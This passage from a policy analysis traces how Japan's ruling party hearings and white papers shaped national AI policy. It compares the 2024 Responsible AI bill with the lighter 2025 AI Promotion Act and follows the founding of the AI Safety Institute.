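| Responsible AI bill, February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designation of developers of large foundation models | No designation; general responsibilities for all businesses that use AI, and for research bodies |
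| Duty to test safety, internally and externally, in high-risk areas | No specific duty; official guidelines |
| Duty to share risk information with companies and government | General duty to cooperate with government measures; the state collects information |
| Duty to protect unreleased model weights | No specific duty; official guidelines |
| Duty to help outsiders find and report weaknesses | No specific duty; official guidelines |
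| Duty to tell users when content comes from AI | No specific duty; official guidelines |
| Duty to publish abilities and limits | No specific duty; transparency is a basic principle |
| Duty to promote research on social risks | No specific duty on developers; the state studies harmful cases |
| Regular compliance reports | None |
| Published assessments and demands for correction | State surveys, guidance and advice |
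| On-site inspections | None |
| Financial or criminal penalties | None |

The Act requires the official guidelines to follow international norms, and the G7's Hiroshima code covers all seven subjects. So the government turned most of the bill's requirements into advice. The Act is broader than the bill in one respect, because its duty to cooperate applies to ordinary businesses as well as a few large developers. But a company that refuses faces no penalty under the Act.

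### Why the government chose a lighter law

Hiroki Habuka, who spoke to the LDP team on behalf of the AI Governance Association in February 2024, later wrote the second CSIS paper. In it, he gives four reasons for the lighter approach: the complexity of AI risks, the difficulty of assessing how safe advanced models are, the easing of American regulation under President Trump, and the LDP's loss of its majority in the October 2024 election.

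The timing makes it less likely that American policy was the main cause. The study group presented its draft report on 26 December 2024, before Trump repealed Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. An outline of the bill from that December, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）の概要* (2025), already described a law built on principles, general responsibilities, a national plan and a headquarters. Trump's election in November could still have influenced both documents, since he had promised the repeal. His election also weakened the argument that Japan needed binding rules to keep up with America.

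The study group was already moving towards lighter rules before either election. In August, Prime Minister Kishida told it to balance innovation with risk, allow for rapid change and keep the rules compatible with those abroad, none of which required a licensing or penalty system. At the end of the September hearing, one member described a shift towards handling AI industry by industry and filling the gaps. Others disagreed, and one said that guidelines alone lacked force.

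Google, Meta and NTT had argued for much of what the group recommended, so they plausibly influenced it. But several panel members held similar views, and the minutes can't show who persuaded whom. Later lobbying is a weaker explanation. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) records 4,557 public comments on the draft report. Companies and other organisations sent 340 of them, many asking that surveys and certification not become excessive. Officials said the resulting changes did not alter the draft's substance.

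Losing its majority probably made it harder for the government to pass any ambitious bill. That loss explains less about why it chose this design, because the public was not clearly hostile to regulation. In a survey the Cabinet Office cited in support of the Act, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulating, compared with 67% of Americans.

The best-supported explanation is the study group's own reasoning, which matches both the final report and the direction of the earlier discussion. Habuka summarises that reasoning as a preference for existing laws that apply regardless of the technology, and for judging risk by actual danger instead of model size.

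Not everyone saw Japan's approach as a retreat. In June 2025 a member of the AI Strategy Council praised it as consistent and called the lack of penalties a strength. According to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the member argued that authorities often hesitate to use harsh powers in unclear cases, and that officials and companies could raise problems more freely without penalties. The minutes don't name the speaker, but it was probably Okada, the only lawyer among the members present, who had helped write the 2024 bill, which included penalties.

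### The remaining disagreements

Habuka argues that AI mostly amplifies risks that existing laws already address. The 2024 bill's drafters were more concerned with what the government could learn before any harm occurred. A fraud law applies to a criminal who uses AI, but officials cannot use it to find out whether a new model can help someone build a weapon. The Act allows the state to investigate, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said it would do so when AI violated people's rights. Investigating is easier after an incident than before a model's release, especially if the developer is abroad and does not cooperate.

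NTT's plan to legislate on the basis of actual harm has a related weakness. At the September hearing, a panel member asked what would happen when companies did not disclose cases of harm. Others pointed out that evidence was coming from responsible companies and that collecting examples of misuse would be the hardest part. Habuka worries that companies that volunteer information will attract criticism while those that stay silent escape it. Binding law would not entirely solve this, because Japan would still have to enforce it against foreign companies.

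The party has since returned to the idea of testing models before release. In *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), the Liberal Democratic Party's AI subcommittee proposed that developers around the world commission Japan's AI Safety Institute to evaluate their most advanced models before launch. This resembles the first duty in the 2024 bill, except that it would be voluntary.

The effect of binding duties on investment is also disputed. NTT warned that preventive rules could hold back innovation, while Microsoft argued that safeguards would allow people to use AI more fully. Neither company's recorded remarks include evidence on investment. Light regulation had not been enough to attract it. In the figures the government used to justify the Act, Japan ranked twelfth in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 13% of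 Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, compared with 30% of Americans. Low trust may be one reason for Japan's slow adoption, but we can't tell from these surveys whether stricter rules on a few large developers would have raised trust.

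## How the hearings reached the white papers and the government

In the Liberal Democratic Party's 2024 white paper, the team called its first paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI. In 2026 the successor subcommittee wrote that the visions in its white papers had reliably become policy. If the hearings shaped the papers and the papers shaped policy, the witnesses had real influence. But the team could also have drawn its conclusions from its advisers, the ministries and foreign examples, and used the witnesses to lend authority to its conclusions. For the first white paper, most of the evidence fits this second account better.

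### The opening quotations

The 2023 paper opens with the remarks by Matsuo, Ataka and Kitano about the scale of the change. The Japanese text introduces them as experts the team had questioned about large language models. The English version wrongly describes them as team members, so a foreign reader would mistake their testimony for the lawmakers' own opinion.

The footnotes show that these three people spoke on those dates and that the drafters found their remarks useful, but don't link the remarks to any recommendation. Matsuo's remark was about white-collar jobs, and the team asked the government to study AI's effects on Japanese industries. But in the passage of the party's draft leading up to that request, the team relied on "recent research" for the effect on jobs and didn't mention Matsuo.

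When the team used experts' opinions to support a policy argument, it did not name the experts. These opinions included the view that Japan would struggle to build a competitive model alone and the concern that the country was investing too little for its national strength.

The government's AI Strategy Council, of which Kitano was a member, soon made the same comparison as he had, likening generative AI to the combustion engine in its May 2023 summary of the issues. He may have repeated the comparison there, or someone may have taken it from the white paper. The comparison is also common enough that the council could have arrived at it independently.

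### From the draft to the April text

The team changed almost nothing in its recommendations between the draft of 30 March and the Liberal Democratic Party's summary of 13 April. Both versions contain 30 recommendations in the same order, most of them word for word the same. Apart from small changes to verb endings, these are the differences:

| Draft, 30 March 2023 | Summary, 13 April 2023 |
|---|---|
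| "Language bias" in foundation models | "Data bias" |
| Supply suitable Japanese-language data | Supply suitable Japan-related data |
| Public data that national and local governments hold | Adds "and others" after local governments |
| Improper interference in democratic processes | Drops "improper", though an earlier slide keeps it |

The summary is a set of slides without most of the draft's reasoning, so the comparison works only for the recommendations.

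Altman met the team on 10 April, between the two versions, and the new wording on data could conceivably reflect that conversation. But the wording may also have changed because the draft covered image generators, and "Japanese-language data" does not accurately describe pictures.

The draft could even have influenced Altman's offers. It was stamped confidential, but Hiroyuki Sanbe's law firm announced its publication in a notice dated 30 March, with links to the full text. If that date is right, OpenAI had eleven days to read what the party wanted before Altman made his offers.

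Unlike Altman, the witnesses of February and March spoke early enough to influence the draft. The last of them, Ren Ito, spoke only one week before the draft's date, which left time to add a point but little time to rethink the 19-page paper.

### The working group, the ministries and foreign examples

The team acknowledged that the working group had helped it a great deal in sorting the issues and writing the text. The group's five members were Takuya Kudo of the consultancy McKinsey and four lawyers, including Sanbe, Atsushi Okada (called "Jun" in earlier English versions, another reading of the same character) and Keiji Tonomura. A notice from Sanbe's firm (Sanbe 2023, in *AI White Paper*) describes the draft as "including recommendations made by Mr. Sanbe's working group". So at least some of the recommendations came from the advisers, though the notice doesn't identify which.

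Officials probably supplied some of the most consequential facts. In the draft, the team reported that the government had no plans for an "AI Strategy 2023" and would cover AI in one chapter of a broader innovation strategy. The Japanese phrasing indicates that the team had been told this, probably by a ministry. The Cabinet Office, which compiles the innovation strategy, had spoken at the opening hearing. The team's leading request was for a new national AI strategy and a central body to direct it, so a hearing may well have shaped the paper.

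Other parts of the paper don't obviously correspond to any hearing. An annex describes how governments use AI, with examples such as Chicago's traffic lights and Denmark's checks on company tax returns, but no foreign government appeared before the team. The team also asked for rules on chatbots in schools. None of the seven hearings had education as its theme, though a witness could have raised it in discussion. The government had issued school guidelines by December 2023, so a recommendation could succeed without a dedicated hearing.

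### From the party to the prime minister

The government began forming its central body while the party was still finishing its paper. On 22 April 2023 the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that the Cabinet Office was forming an AI Strategy Team of several ministries and that the team would first meet two days later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*.

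Prime Minister Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council on 9 May, the day the party handed him the white paper. Jiji Press reported that he did so at a separate meeting with six people in their thirties and forties. They included Daisuke Okanohara, a co-founder of Preferred Networks, and Fumiko Kudo, who later joined the government's AI policy study group. The council met on 11 May, so the government must have been recruiting its members before the handover. The draft of the white paper was six weeks old by the handover, so it could still have prompted the decision to create the council.

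The government created the council by reorganising an earlier AI council, according to *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), a news item from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). Matsuo's slides of May 2024 lend the party some support, because his timeline of Japanese AI policy lists the founding of the LDP team as the first domestic event. But he had been a witness before he chaired the council, so he is hardly neutral.

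The 2024 paper's path into government is easier to trace, at least for its slogan. The communications ministry's website carries the paper as reference material for a meeting, so officials had access to it. At a government meeting on 26 December 2024, Taira, by then digital minister, credited the party team with the vision of the world's most AI-friendly country. Prime Minister Ishiba closed the same meeting by promising to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and deploy AI. Both statements are in the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). This evidence links the white paper to the government but doesn't trace the slogan to anything a witness said.

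### Witnesses and advisers on government panels

Several people who had helped the team later advised the government. Official lists, starting with the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), confirm these posts. The study group began work in 2024, and the 2025 expert panel advises the government under the AI Promotion Act.

| Person | Role with the party team | Government bodies, with the date of a list |
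|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo | Witness from February 2023 | Chair of the council (11 May 2023), study group (26 December 2024) and expert panel (19 September 2025) |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Witness, March 2023 | Council (11 May 2023); expert panel (19 September 2025) |
| Atsushi Okada | Working group, 2023 | Council (11 May 2023); expert panel (19 September 2025) |
| Shinichi Yamaguchi | Witness in the second round | Council (11 May 2023); expert panel (19 September 2025) |
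| Keiji Tonomura | Working group, 2023 | Study group (26 December 2024) |
| Naoto Ikegai | Witness, January and February 2024 | Study group (26 December 2024); expert panel (19 September 2025) |
| Ren Ito | Witness, March 2023 | Expert panel (19 September 2025) |

When the council first met, three of its eight members had already worked with the team, Matsuo and Kitano as witnesses and Okada as an adviser. Their prominence explains much of this overlap. Matsuo, for example, was already submitting papers to a government economic council before the party published anything. Yamaguchi did not speak in the first round, so he probably did not get his seat because of a hearing. Ito joined the expert panel two and a half years after his hearing, as a co-founder of a different company, the Tokyo AI developer Sakana AI.

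By 2024 the party was also hearing from people who already advised the government. Kunihiro Tanaka, president of Sakura Internet, sat on the council from its first meeting, ten months before his company appeared at a party hearing.

Ikegai is the best example of a person bringing an idea with him. He had helped present the Responsible AI bill, whose binding duties the AI Promotion Act left out. According to the minutes of the expert panel's first meeting, he asked for official guidelines with a specific code of conduct for foundation-model developers that meet certain conditions. He also defended co-regulation, the approach behind the bill. The guidelines would restore part of the bill in a softer form. As an expert on the subject, though, Ikegai would probably have said the same if the party had never invited him.

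### The AI Safety Institute

From the dates alone, the AI Safety Institute looks like the party's clearest success. On 14 December 2023, the party's digital headquarters published an urgent recommendation on AI safety. It asked the government to create a safety institute that would span the ministries, include experts in security and cybersecurity, and work with its British and American counterparts. The government announced the institute at the AI Strategy Council one week later and opened it on 14 February 2024.

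| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit |
| 7 November 2023 | The AI Strategy Council discusses how to secure compliance with AI guidelines |
| 14 December 2023 | The party recommends a safety institute |
| 21 December 2023 | The government announces the institute |
| 14 February 2024 | The institute opens |
| 29 February 2024 | Ministries hold their first joint meeting on it |

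The recommendation came a week before the announcement, but the dates don't show when the government made its decision. A week is very little time for several ministries to agree on a new body, so officials had probably started earlier, and the party may have known. But party lawmakers could also have pressed for the institute in private for weeks before they published their request.

In the same document, the party also asked for work towards legislation to secure compliance with the AI guidelines. The Cabinet Office's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records that compliance was already on the council's agenda on 7 November, although the agenda item does not mention legislation.

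The institute's design fits the recommendation fairly well. It belongs to an existing public agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, but many ministries take part. National security, police and defence officials attended the first joint meeting along with the heads of research institutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024). But Britain and the United States had announced similar bodies, and the party cited both of these without citing any hearing or witness.

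In late 2025 a hearing did come shortly before a recommendation. The subcommittee heard Akiko Murakami, the institute's director, on 26 November, discussed a draft on 17 December and published its emergency proposal two days later. Murakami's institute stood to gain from the proposal, which called for doubling its staff, seconding people to it from every ministry and paying salaries above the civil-service scale.

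Even so, the idea predated the hearing. In September a member of the government's expert panel had asked for more staff and money for the institute, and the minister in charge had called strengthening it extremely important. The subcommittee told the government to start with funds from the supplementary budget. The hearing may have supplied the details and added some political weight to a general aim the minister had already accepted.

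### Who was missing

The lists up to March 2024 name dozens of companies but no creators' association, trade union or consumer group, which is a weakness in the evidence the team gathered. The team opened its first paper with a warning about nearly all white-collar work without hearing from a union, and it asked for guidelines on AI and copyright without hearing from an association of the people whose work developers use for training. Officials and academics could describe the interests of workers and creators, but they were not accountable to members as a union or association is.

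A party team arguably need not represent everyone, because the government consults more widely before it legislates. Yuka Kakinuma, from a national association of consumer advisers, sat on the study group, and the group heard from about 15 experts and organisations. At the December 2024 meeting a member, probably Kakinuma, described scams that use deepfakes and called for strict legislation against fraud. Yohei Sadoshima, whose company represents manga artists and novelists, had been on the AI Strategy Council since 2023.

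About 2,000 individuals also commented in the public consultation on the study group's report. Roughly three quarters of their comments were about misinformation and regulation, according to the Cabinet Office. In response, officials added examples of possible duties to label AI content and to tell people when they are using an AI service.

But the study group first met in August 2024, after both white papers. People who join at that stage can more easily object to a proposal than add a new subject to the agenda. Their place was also not secure, as neither Kakinuma nor any other consumer group representative was among the 16 members who attended the expert panel's first meeting in September 2025.

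### The 2026 white paper

The successor subcommittee later filled one of these gaps. On 16 April 2026 it held a session called "AI for Creators" with a copyright-clearance association, the publishing platform note and a group of associations concerned with AI voices. The day before, it had met a labour economist and the labour ministry to discuss work. The list in the Liberal Democratic Party's 2026 white paper still includes no trade union or consumer group.

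That list also gives 17 March 2026 as the date of Shane Legg's hearing. He appeared with a Google DeepMind colleague, Shane Gu, to discuss the arrival of artificial general intelligence and Japan's prospects. The subcommittee used Legg's remark on the opening page to convey the size of the change, as the team had done with Matsuo's and Kitano's remarks in 2023.

The hearings and the paper match much more closely than in 2023. At least seven sections share a name with a hearing, including those on defence, education, creators and mobility. The subcommittee appears to have settled the outline first and then invited speakers for each section, because the hearings came so close to the drafting. It held the mobility hearing on 21 April, for example, and met to compile the paper two days later. Witnesses could still have influenced a section's content, but they probably had little say in which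 subjects the paper covered.

The subcommittee also claimed that the comprehensive legal framework it had proposed became the AI Promotion Act. That is only partly true, since the Act lacks the binding duties that the team had called for in 2024. The list of hearings doesn't show how the party's position changed in between. Its 26 meetings begin on 23 October 2025, and neither this list nor the 2024 one covers the previous 19 months, when the government designed the Act and the Diet passed it.
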